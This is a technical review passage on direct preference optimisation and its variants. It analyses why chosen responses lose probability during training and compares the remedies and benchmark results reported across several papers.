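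### What separates harm from improvement

Sorting the cases by what happened to the chosen responses and to the model's behaviour fills all four cells:

| | Chosen responses lost probability | Chosen responses kept or gained probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour improved or held up** | Chat training on UltraFeedback; GSM8K from the chat model | ARC-Challenge; refusals with gold responses; tool calls after 100 steps |
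| **Behaviour got worse** | Refusals with the model's own samples; GSM8K after SFT; tool calls after 150 steps | Object recognition in InternVL3; possibly MATH after SFT |

A fall in the chosen responses' probability is therefore a poor predictor of harm by itself. Harm depends more on how many of the likely alternatives are acceptable. A chat prompt has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. But most alternatives to a correct step in a calculation are wrong, so probability lost by that step may well move to an error.

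Falling likelihood can also do harm when a model should refuse a request, though this is less obvious because there are many ways to refuse. Having many acceptable responses can give little protection here because refusals resemble one another. Training that makes one refusal less likely can make them all less likely, leaving mostly compliance.

Similarity between the two responses helps predict displacement, but it doesn't determine whether displacement does harm. Yang and colleagues measured the two responses' gradients before DPO and found a positive dot product in 71.4% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, yet the models' chat scores rose. In the refusal data, by contrast, most of the rejected responses were themselves acceptable. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can be partly acceptable too, since it may contain many correct steps before the mistake. In both cases, the loss lowers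 the likelihood of text that the model should keep producing.

Longer training made things worse in the experiments of Shi and colleagues and probably in Tang's, but DPO after SFT lowered accuracy on GSM8K in less than one and a half passes. The number of passes is a poor way to compare these runs because their datasets differ so much in size. Five passes through Tang's 161 pairs took only 100 steps, while one pass through UltraFeedback takes nearly 2,000 at the batch size Shi and colleagues used. Learning rates also differ between the studies, so a number of steps that is safe in one setting can't be assumed safe in another.

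## Losses that stop at a finite margin or penalise distance from the reference

DPO has two faults on separable pairs. Its margin has no finite optimum, and its loss stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses lose equal amounts of log-probability. Either fault can cause trouble without the other. In the tabular model, a single pair's margin grows without limit while the chosen response only gains probability. A loss with a finite target can reach it even as both responses become far less likely than before. Most remedies that change the loss's target fix only the first fault.

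### IPO

Let D be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the DPO margin is beta × D. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* gives the IPO loss for one pair as

loss = ( D − 1/(2 × tau) )²

The constant tau plays the same role as beta, and a larger tau means a smaller target. The target is 5 nats at tau = 0.1 and 50 nats at tau = 0.01. It is finite because IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues blamed DPO's infinite rewards on maximising the log-odds of that probability instead. When raters disagree, the best D is a weighted average of the positive and negative targets. If 80% of them prefer the first response and tau is 0.1, it is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or 3 nats.

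The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, not on their individual values. At tau = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a loss of zero, as do −30 and −35, because both pairs differ by 5.

The chosen response can therefore become less likely on the way to the target, and Razin and colleagues observed this displacement under IPO. The finite target can still limit how large the displacement gets. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (1.5, 1), the chosen response loses 0.5 nats for every 1.25 nats added to the gap, so it would lose 2 nats by the time IPO reached its target gap of 5. Under DPO at beta = 0.1, it would lose 20 nats by the time the margin reached 5, which is a gap of 50 nats, and it would keep falling after that.

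Giving every pair the same fixed target causes a different problem when pairs share responses. Suppose that raters prefer A to B and B to C, and that IPO's target is 5 nats for each pair. IPO can meet both targets by putting A 10 nats above C. If someone adds the pair A over C, which agrees with the other two, its target is also 5 nats, and IPO can't meet all three. The best compromise puts A only 6.7 nats above C, so adding evidence that A is better than C shrinks the gap between them. Fisch and colleagues prove that for a chain of n responses, the distance from top to bottom is n − 1 times the target with neighbouring pairs alone, and 2(n − 1)/n times the target with every pair included. With ten responses, the distance drops from 9 times the target to 1.8 times.

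### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but assumes that a fraction e of the labels are wrong:

loss = −(1 − e) × log sigmoid(m) − e × log sigmoid(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is sigmoid(m) − (1 − e), which is zero when sigmoid(m) = 1 − e. The optimal margin is therefore

m = log( (1 − e) / e )

At e = 0.1, the optimal margin is log 9, or about 2.2, which requires the gap to rise by about 22 nats at beta = 0.1. At e = 0.01, the optimal margin is about 4.6, which requires a rise of about 46 nats. Every pair has the same finite optimum as if a fraction 1 − e of a large group of raters had preferred the chosen response.

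Beyond the optimum, the label-smoothed loss pulls the margin back with a weight that never exceeds e, whereas IPO's pull grows in proportion to the overshoot. Label smoothing is therefore more tolerant of pairs that go past their target, and the problem with chains is less severe. At e = 0.1, adding A over C to the other two pairs shrinks the margin between A and C from 4.4 to 3.3, a fall of a quarter, compared with a third under IPO.

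The loss still depends only on m, so the level is as unconstrained as before. The method also applies one error rate to all pairs, so an obvious preference and a near tie have the same target.

### Copying the differences of a reward model

Reward distillation gives each pair its own target. A developer first trains a separate reward model r, and then trains the language model with

loss = ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − m )²

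where m is the margin of y1 over y2. The optimum for a single pair is a margin equal to the reward difference, which is finite because a reward model's outputs are. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0, with beta equal to 2 × tau.

Distillation relies on the developer to stop training the reward model, or regularise it, before its scores diverge, and then to hold those scores fixed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues thought RLHF had this protection and DPO lacked it.

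Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser over all policies is also the RLHF optimum for r, provided that the data give every pair of possible responses a positive probability. The result doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. With only two responses per prompt, the loss fixes the difference between their log-ratios to the reference, but both log-ratios can still rise or fall together. Distillation can in principle constrain the policy further, because the reward model can score any number of unlabelled responses, and each added response fixes another probability relative to the others.

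The main experiment tested whether distillation works with misleading data. Fisch and colleagues relabelled Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, which also judged the results. They chose training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the full relabelled data, longer summaries won 61% of the pairs in which one was clearly longer, so the sets in which they usually lost reversed the overall relationship between length and preference.

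When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best version used five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. For each batch, training matched the language model's implied rewards to whichever of the five was already closest. On data that favoured short summaries, this was often a model with the opposite bias. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

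IPO also has a finite target, so a finite optimum can't explain why distillation did better than IPO. The reward models probably generalised better from the biased data. The test also favoured distillation, because another reward model's scores may be easier for a reward model to imitate than human raters' judgements.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences between methods were small. A judge model preferred DPO's responses to the SFT model's in 64.2% of cases, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for distillation from the ensemble. When single-model distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of cases.

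### Reversing the KL penalty

Fisch and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to DPO itself:

loss = DPO loss + gamma × KL(p_ref ‖ p)

The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. Unlike the RLHF penalty, KL(p ‖ p_ref), the penalty KL(p_ref ‖ p) goes to infinity as the model's probability of a response goes to zero, because it averages over responses that the reference model would write, including that one.

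They found the optimum by estimating the penalty from the two responses in each pair while holding the chosen response's probability fixed. The best margin is then log(beta/gamma − 1). If beta is ten times gamma, the margin is 2.2, the same as with label smoothing at an error rate of 10%. Unlike label smoothing, the penalty grows when both responses lose probability, so it acts on the probabilities themselves as well as on the margin between them.

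In the length-bias experiment, this version of DPO did not improve on the methods that used distillation. In theory it addresses both faults, but neither was necessarily the main obstacle on those data.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Another approach replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Write t for the ratio p/p_ref of a response. An f-divergence is the sum, over all responses, of p_ref × f(t) for some function f with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence has f(t) = t log t. Repeating the DPO derivation with a suitable f gives the usual logistic loss with a new margin:

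m = beta × ( f′(t_chosen) − f′(t_rejected) )

where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f′(t) is log t + 1, and the constant cancels to leave the DPO margin.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, so that f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 + t log t and f′(t) = t + log t. For responses that have become much more likely, the new term t dominates f′(t). If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/beta, compared with about exp(R/beta) under KL alone. With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

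This is the restraint that DPO lacked in their example with four responses, where a wrong guess about an unseen response led to disaster. With the same wrong reward function, ten pairs and beta = 0.1, the two optimal policies are:

| Response | Reference | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usually chosen) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 1 (unseen, truly best) | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| 2 (unseen, wrongly rated best) | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
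| 3 (usually rejected) | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for the chi-squared version.

The accompanying theorem compares the trained model with any other policy. Let C be the average, over the responses that this other policy writes, of how many times more likely it makes them than the reference model does. If it always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, C is 2. If the reference model gives that answer once in a million attempts, C is a million. With n training pairs, the trained model's average reward falls short of the other policy's by at most

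constant × V × exp(2R) × √( C × log(N/delta) / n )

where V limits the differences between the rewards the model can imply, N is the number of policies it can represent, and delta is the probability that the bound fails. The important part is C, which concerns only the policy in the comparison. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, so one badly covered policy is enough to spoil them.

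The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, that the language model can represent the optimal policy, and that the developer has tuned beta for the policy in question. Its constants are also large, since exp(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5.

The new margin alone has no finite optimum on separable pairs, because log t still goes to minus infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore clip the margin at 2R, beyond which the loss is flat. The loss now depends on the overall level of the two probabilities, but it only weakly discourages both from falling. With ratios of 2 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the margin is 2.89 × beta, and dividing both ratios by 100 reduces it to 1.40 × beta. Dividing them by another 100 reduces it by only 0.01 × beta more, because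 the loss is by then almost the same as DPO's.

In the runs on Reddit summaries where DPO's win rate fell with every extra epoch, the chi-squared method held up much better. At beta = 0.05, its win rate against the baseline was 56.5% after one epoch, statistically indistinguishable from DPO's. After four epochs it was 48.0%, ten points above DPO's. At beta = 0.005, where DPO failed almost completely, it stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%. Quality still declined by the fourth epoch, so the method slowed over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

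### A penalty that covers only the training responses

Pipano and colleagues ask which functions f can replace t log t. If f′(t) has a limit as t goes to zero, the DPO derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. A limit of minus infinity forces the optimal policy to give every response some probability, so every reward can be recovered from a ratio. The function does not have to be convex, although earlier work assumed it did.

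Their other result concerns what the loss leaves out. Consider a variant of the RLHF problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data, so that unseen responses can gain any amount of probability for free. At the optimum, moving a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, or back, can't improve the objective. This requires

r(chosen) − beta × f′(t_chosen) = r(rejected) − beta × f′(t_rejected)

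Rearranging gives the reward difference that goes into the loss. The equation does not depend on whether the penalty also covers other responses, so the original problem and the variant lead to the same loss. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore consistent with both the problem that DPO was meant to solve and the variant, which does not protect unseen responses.

The variant has a worrying optimum, because it can make even chosen responses less likely than they were under the reference. Suppose that some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of a training response y. Moving probability from y to the unseen response gains at least as much reward as it loses and incurs no new penalty. The policy can therefore be optimal only if lowering y's probability further would not reduce the penalty on y, which means f′(t) ≤ 0. For KL, this is log t + 1 ≤ 0, so t is at most 1/e. Every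 training response that meets the assumption, chosen or rejected, must lose at least 1 nat of log-probability relative to the reference. If the unseen response's reward is higher by 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the loss is at least 3 nats. Pipano and colleagues regard the assumption as mild, because a prompt usually has two training responses and a vast number of unseen ones.

They conclude that f should have its minimum at t = 1 or above. KL has its minimum at 0.37 and the chi-squared version at 0.57. They prove that this condition is necessary to avoid the forced fall in the variant, but not that it is sufficient to prevent displacement.

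Another weakness of the condition is that it depends on how one writes f. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the loss. The divergence over all responses stays the same because both sets of probabilities sum to one, and the loss stays the same because both f′ terms change by the same constant. For example, t log t − t + 1 still gives the KL divergence and the DPO loss, but its minimum is at t = 1. DPO therefore meets the condition when written this way, so we can't use the position of the minimum to identify which losses cause displacement.

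### SquaredPO

The loss that Pipano and colleagues propose, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is not convex. Its derivative is (log t)/t, so the margin is

m = beta × ( (log t_chosen)/t_chosen − (log t_rejected)/t_rejected )

This is DPO with a separate beta for each response, equal to beta/t, which grows as the response becomes less likely. They expect this to protect a chosen response whose probability is falling, because each further drop reduces the margin by more.

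The table shows how much a response with a given log-ratio contributes to the margin, before multiplying by beta:

| Log-ratio | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2.7 |
| −2 | −2 | −14.8 |
| −5 | −5 | −742 |

A rise in the chosen response's log-ratio adds almost nothing to the margin, at most 0.37, so nearly all the margin has to come from the rejected response. Beta grows for that response too, and by more, since it has usually fallen further. If the log-ratios go from 0 and −1 to −1 and −2, the margin rises from 2.7 × beta to 12.1 × beta. An equal fall in both log-ratios therefore lowers the SquaredPO loss but leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

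A simpler reason to expect less displacement is that SquaredPO can reach a large margin with little change in the log-ratios. At beta = 0.01, if the chosen response's log-probability stays the same, the rejected response's must fall by 4.7 nats to reach a margin of 5, compared with 500 nats under DPO. The SquaredPO margin still has no finite optimum.

The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, with beta = 0.01 for every method. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell during the first epoch, 99.6% fell again in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. Comparing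 SquaredPO with DPO at a much larger beta would show how much of this difference comes from the shape of the loss rather than from the smaller movement.

GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the model before training:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it never did much better than the untrained model's 50%. A method that barely changed the model would give similar numbers. On the general benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the three methods scored almost the same after one epoch, with DPO very slightly ahead. Pipano and colleagues did not tune the settings for their own loss, so it may do better with tuning.

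### An ensemble that must agree

Any one DPO model may go wrong, so PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, combines several and relies on their errors being different. It splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate adapter on each, using a DPO loss modified by adding a positive constant to the margin. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the L models assigns to it, after adjusting for differences in scale, and rescales the results to sum to one.

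Suppose the probability of the chosen response A has fallen to 0.3 in two models. The first gives C a probability of 0.69 and D 0.01, and the second gives C 0.01 and D 0.69. An ensemble that takes the minimum probability for each response gets 0.3 for A and 0.01 each for C and D. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A 0.94, so the ensemble restores the probability that A lost in both models.

This works only if the members move the lost probability to different outputs. Training on different pairs makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the collapse experiments with Llama-2, runs with different random seeds ended on the same repeated tokens, and taking the minimum over such models would not remove them.

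Like the guarantee for the chi-squared method, this theoretical guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy rather than the worst policy. But it does not require the pairs to come from the reference model, which is an advantage for datasets like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. However, the proof covers only a tabular model, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is too loose to be useful for a real dataset.

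In practice, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off where DPO's rose and fell. Each method's best epoch gave these win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Two or three ensemble members were enough. With more, Zephyr and Mistral got worse because each member had less training data. Barla and colleagues used a faster version that takes the minimum probability across members for each token. The exact method, which draws a whole response from one member and rejects it if the others assign it too low a probability, gave better text. Both methods sample from several models instead of producing a single set of weights, so a developer can't easily use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

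### Which fault each loss addresses

The two faults need separate tests. The first is whether the loss for a separable pair reaches its minimum at a finite margin. The second is how the loss changes when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount.

| Method | Finite minimum | Effect of an equal fall in both responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | None |
| IPO | Yes | None |
| Label smoothing | Yes | None |
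| Reward distillation | Yes | None |
| DPO with KL(p_ref ‖ p) | Yes | Penalty grows |
| Chi-squared | Only with clipping | Loss rises, but hardly at all once both are unlikely |
| SquaredPO | No | Loss usually falls |
| Each member of PEPO | No | None |

IPO, label smoothing and distillation stop the margin from diverging, but they reduce displacement only because they stop widening the margin sooner. SquaredPO fails both tests and still reduced displacement in training, which suggests that how far a model has to move can matter more than where its loss has a minimum. Only the added KL penalty resists a joint fall in the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses however far they have fallen, and it does so by rewarding probability on both. Methods that act directly on the chosen response avoid rewarding the rejected one.

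## Holding up the chosen response and choosing better pairs

Because DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal strength, both can become less likely when their gradients are similar. Developers can change the balance between the two pushes, or they can pick pairs in which the pushes interfere less.

### Two pushes of unequal strength

One formula covers most losses that change the balance. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that any loss that depends only on a pair's two log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

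u × a − v × b

where a and b are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The loss determines the two numbers u and v, which are normally positive. In DPO, both equal beta times the gradient weight. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

- u × |a|² − v × (a · b) for the chosen response, and
- u × (a · b) − v × |b|² for the rejected response.

When a · b is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise exactly when

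(a · b) / |a|² ≤ u/v ≤ |b|² / (a · b)

In the earlier example with a = (1, 0) and b = (1.5, 1), these limits are 1.5 and 2.17. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both responses fall. With a ratio of 3, both would rise. The range narrows as the gradients get closer to parallel and shrinks to a single point when they are parallel. The condition describes one pair at one moment, so other pairs can still push the chosen response down.

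### The NLL term

The most common remedy subtracts lambda × log p(chosen) from the DPO loss, which adds lambda to u and leaves v alone. Razin and colleagues prove that this adds lambda × |a|² to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. Write w for beta times the gradient weight. A chosen response that would otherwise fall stops falling when

lambda ≥ w × ( (a · b) / |a|² − 1 )

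In the example, lambda must be at least half of w. With beta = 0.1, w starts at 0.05, so the minimum is 0.025. If lambda is above about 0.058, the rejected response rises as well.

This range shifts down during training because w shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, it runs from 0.0003 to 0.0008, so a lambda that suited the first step is far too large. The NLL term then raises the log-probabilities of both responses, and in the example it raises the rejected one's faster because a · b is larger than |a|². If the gradients stayed fixed and lambda were 0.025, the NLL term would stop DPO from widening the margin beyond about 2.2. The term can therefore give the margin a finite limit in exactly the pairs where DPO alone would lower the chosen response's log-probability.

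Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, regard the growing influence of the NLL term as a weakness. With the common settings beta = 0.1 and lambda = 1, the NLL term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Training may then become little more than SFT, which could take the model far from the reference and cause overfitting. But the imbalance depends on how the NLL term is scaled. If it averages over tokens while the DPO margin sums over them, a weight of 1 on a 200-token response corresponds to a lambda of 0.005, and DPO's pull is ten times as strong as the NLL term's at the start of training.

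The term raised accuracy on GSM8K in the experiments described earlier, and Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusal rates. Even with the term, most of the released probability went to a single token in long runs.

### Chosen responses held up, other abilities lost

Keeping the chosen responses likely does not necessarily protect the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs, most of them answers to questions about company filings, for 180 steps with eight random seeds. The loss compared average log-probabilities per token with those of a reference model, at beta = 0.5, plus a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term weighted at 0.5.

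At the end, the chosen responses' average log-probability per token was within 0.1 nats of its starting value. That of the rejected responses had fallen by about 14 nats in the 4-bit version of the model used for training, or by 6 nats at higher precision. Yuan tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer's log-probability (nats per token) |
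|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON format | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assign a question to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Correct answers to the test questions lost probability even though the chosen responses in the training pairs did not. The NLL term directly raises the probability of only the responses it is applied to. But missing training examples can't fully explain the drop, because the pairs contained neither the extraction format nor the category labels, yet extraction was hardly affected.

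In the category task, the model invented plausible-looking labels that were not among the five valid ones in 20% of answers midway through training and 11% at the end. It also chose the wrong valid label more and more often, in up to 26% of answers.

Yuan did not train a model without the NLL term, so the term may have reduced the damage, contributed to it or made no difference. The loss was also unusually strong. By the earlier stopping-margin formula, it widens the gap by 10 nats per token before it stops, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary DPO.

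### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and others proposed, penalises the chosen response only when it falls below its reference probability. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the margin becomes

m − c × beta × max( 0, −(chosen log-ratio) )

where c is a positive constant. While the chosen response is below the reference, u is 1 + c times v. Otherwise the two are equal, as in DPO. In the example, c must be at least 0.5 to stop the fall. Unlike the threshold for lambda, this one stays the same as the margin grows, because the gradient weight shrinks both pushes together.

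Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach zero while the chosen response has any positive probability, if the rejected response's probability goes to zero fast enough. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, with beta = 0.1 and c = 5. The penalty then takes 10 off the margin, and a further fall of 100 nats in the rejected response's log-probability would offset it. DPO-Positive therefore discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

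### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Three other methods keep DPO's term for the chosen response and change the one for the rejected response:

- DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f below 1.
- Bounded DPO (BDPO), from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of k parts the trained model's probability and 1 − k parts the reference model's.
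- Gradient gating, from Mouiche and Bahi, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor g that shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely.

The table below gives the margins in terms of C and R, the chosen and rejected log-ratios. The last column shows what stops the chosen response's probability from falling in the example.

| Method | Margin | u/v | Condition in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
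| DPO-Shift | beta × (C − f × R) | 1/f | f at most 0.67 |
| BDPO | beta × (C − log(k × exp(R) + 1 − k)) | 1/k at first, then rising as R falls | k at most 0.67 at the start |
| Gating | beta × (C − g × R) | 1/g | g at most 0.67 |

DPO-Shift gives up some margin to protect the chosen response. It multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor f below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that the change in the chosen log-probability after one step differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × (a · b), where a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The difference in margin is proportional to (1 − f) × (a · b − |b|²), which was negative for 81.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Their averages for Llama 3 8B imply that for each nat by which the chosen log-probability is higher than under DPO, the margin is about 4 nats narrower.

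They therefore recommend an f close to 1. In the example, f = 0.95 would help only slightly in a single step, changing the chosen response by −0.43 instead of −0.5. Yet this setting produced the large improvement in perplexity described earlier, so small differences must add up over a run. One reason is that with f below 1, an equal fall in both responses reduces the margin. But the benefit is not consistent. In Mouiche and Bahi's test on Pythia-410M, the chosen responses lost 10.60 nats under DPO-Shift, only 1.3 less than under DPO.

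In BDPO, the rejected response can add at most −beta × log(1 − k) to the margin, however unlikely it becomes. When k = 0.5, this limit is 0.69 × beta. Cho and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. With a single pair, the margin starts at zero and stays nonnegative as long as the loss never rises. C must then be at least log(k × exp(R) + 1 − k), which is more than log(1 − k). The chosen response therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − k of its reference probability. With k = 0.5, its log probability can fall by no more than 0.69 nats.

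The floor is much weaker with more pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss for one pair rises. With two pairs and beta = 0.1, the same argument doesn't rule out a drop of almost 12 nats in the log-probability of one chosen response. BDPO also becomes more like SFT during training, because raising the probability of the chosen response soon becomes the only way to reduce the loss. With a single pair, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the chosen response.

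In the main version of gating,

g = sigmoid( 50 × (s − 0.1) )

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The factor is 0.99 at s = 0.2 and 0.5 at s = 0.1, and it never falls below 0.007. These are Mouiche and Bahi's results for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, in nats:

| Method | Chosen responses | Unrelated text | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
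| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| DPO with gating | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

IPO and gated DPO widened the gap by the same amount. Compared with DPO, the chosen responses ended 13 nats higher with gating and 11 nats higher with IPO, which has no gate, so most of the improvement from gating may come from widening the gap less. With gating, unrelated text also lost 6 nats less than under IPO.

The gate also depends on a well-chosen threshold. Mouiche and Bahi lowered it from 0.1 to 0.03 in a version that started from a model with extra SFT on the rejected responses. The gate then hardly activated, and the chosen responses lost 5.42 nats.

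### Reward calibration

Instead of fixing the balance in advance, Chen and colleagues adjust it during training. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes at each step so that

u/v = |b| / |a|

This is the middle of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the ratio is 1.80. For the same step size, the chosen response then gains 0.23, whereas under DPO it would lose 0.5, and the gap widens about half as fast. To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the model's last trainable layers and smooth the estimates over several steps. This added about 4% to the training time of Mistral-7B.

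Calibration raised DPO's average score across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral gain comes almost entirely from an implausible baseline. Uncalibrated DPO scored 22.7% on the four-option ARC questions, no better than guessing, yet it solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems. A run with a different loss solved no GSM8K problems but had exactly the same scores as DPO on ARC and two other benchmarks. These figures may contain an error. Calibration did not change SimPO's average of 36.4.

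Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2, as scored by a judge model. Its learning rate was 0.0001, at least 200 times the rates used for the 7-billion-parameter models, so displacement may have been unusually severe. Chen and colleagues describe calibration on Mistral mainly as a way to stabilise weak runs.

### More distinct pairs

Changing the loss doesn't fix pairs whose responses are too similar to be worth comparing. Yang and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. In another, both responses are printed as "Female." If two responses really are identical, their gradients cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. Near-duplicates are riskier because the loss still pushes their probabilities apart.

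Razin and colleagues tested data selection in their refusal experiments, where ordinary DPO had made the models refuse less often. They ranked the pairs by a length-normalised CHES score and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an NLL term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. When they kept more than that, the chosen responses became less probable and refusal rates dropped again.

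The filter mostly favoured pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which show the model what to refuse. A developer who already has labels for refusals could select such pairs directly, without computing any scores. None of the four conditions in the main comparison was a random 5% of the data, so having fewer pairs could also have contributed to the result. But dataset size can't explain why training only on pairs with two responses of the same type lowered refusal rates.

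CHES filtering takes little compute, but the scores depend on the model, so a developer has to recompute them for each new one. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs may also remove too many of the pairs needed to teach fine distinctions, such as which of two good explanations is clearer, because the responses in those pairs are similar.

### Sampling from the current model

Another way to improve the data is to collect new pairs from the model as it changes. Cho and colleagues cite Xu and others, who attribute DPO's tendency to favour unseen responses to the lack of sampling during training. Sampling could help in the example with responses A, B and C, where Policy 2 gives the unseen response C a probability of 0.92. If a developer draws two responses from that policy, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one is C. Raters can then compare C with other responses, and the next round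 of training can lower its probability if it is bad.

The strongest evidence against relying on the model's own samples comes from the refusal experiments, where the harmful pairs were sampled from the model itself. Sampling can reveal a bad response that has gained probability, but the samples tend to resemble each other, so the two responses in a pair may not be distinct.

Results from reinforcement learning are mixed too. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO on a fixed dataset with SGRPO, which repeatedly samples groups of answers from the current model and scores each one relative to its group. These are the shares of test problems that Qwen 2.5 models solved:

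| Model size and test | DPO | SGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 26.5% | 26.6% |

SGRPO differs from DPO in its loss and feedback as well as in its sampling, so sampling may not be the reason for the 9-point gain. Sampling from the current model also doesn't guarantee stable training. CISPO samples this way too, and it left the 1.5-billion-parameter model solving only 5% of GSM8K problems, down from 31% before training.

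### Twenty losses on one benchmark

Most of these remedies come from papers that use different models, data and tests. Li compared 20 losses, including plain DPO, under the same conditions, using each to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B five times on pairs that the model had generated for GSM8K's training problems. Because 19 comparisons with DPO would often produce a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. No loss beat DPO by this standard, and SimPO was significantly worse.

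| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (SFT plus a preference term) | 53.9% | +4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 points | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 points | 0.061 |
| CPO (NLL term, no reference model) | 51.4% | +1.7 points | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 points | below 0.0001 |

Li's data are too noisy to support the conclusion that developers can safely use plain DPO. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs, so a loss function would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li's claim that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference can't be right, because differences of about four points failed the test.

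In three separate runs of each loss, with a corrected method of varying the random seed, IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6 points. This suggests that the choice of loss can matter on this task.

SimPO's poor result may be partly due to Li's use of beta = 0.1, far below the usual 2 to 2.5. However, the same value gave the best GSM8K score at 7 billion parameters.

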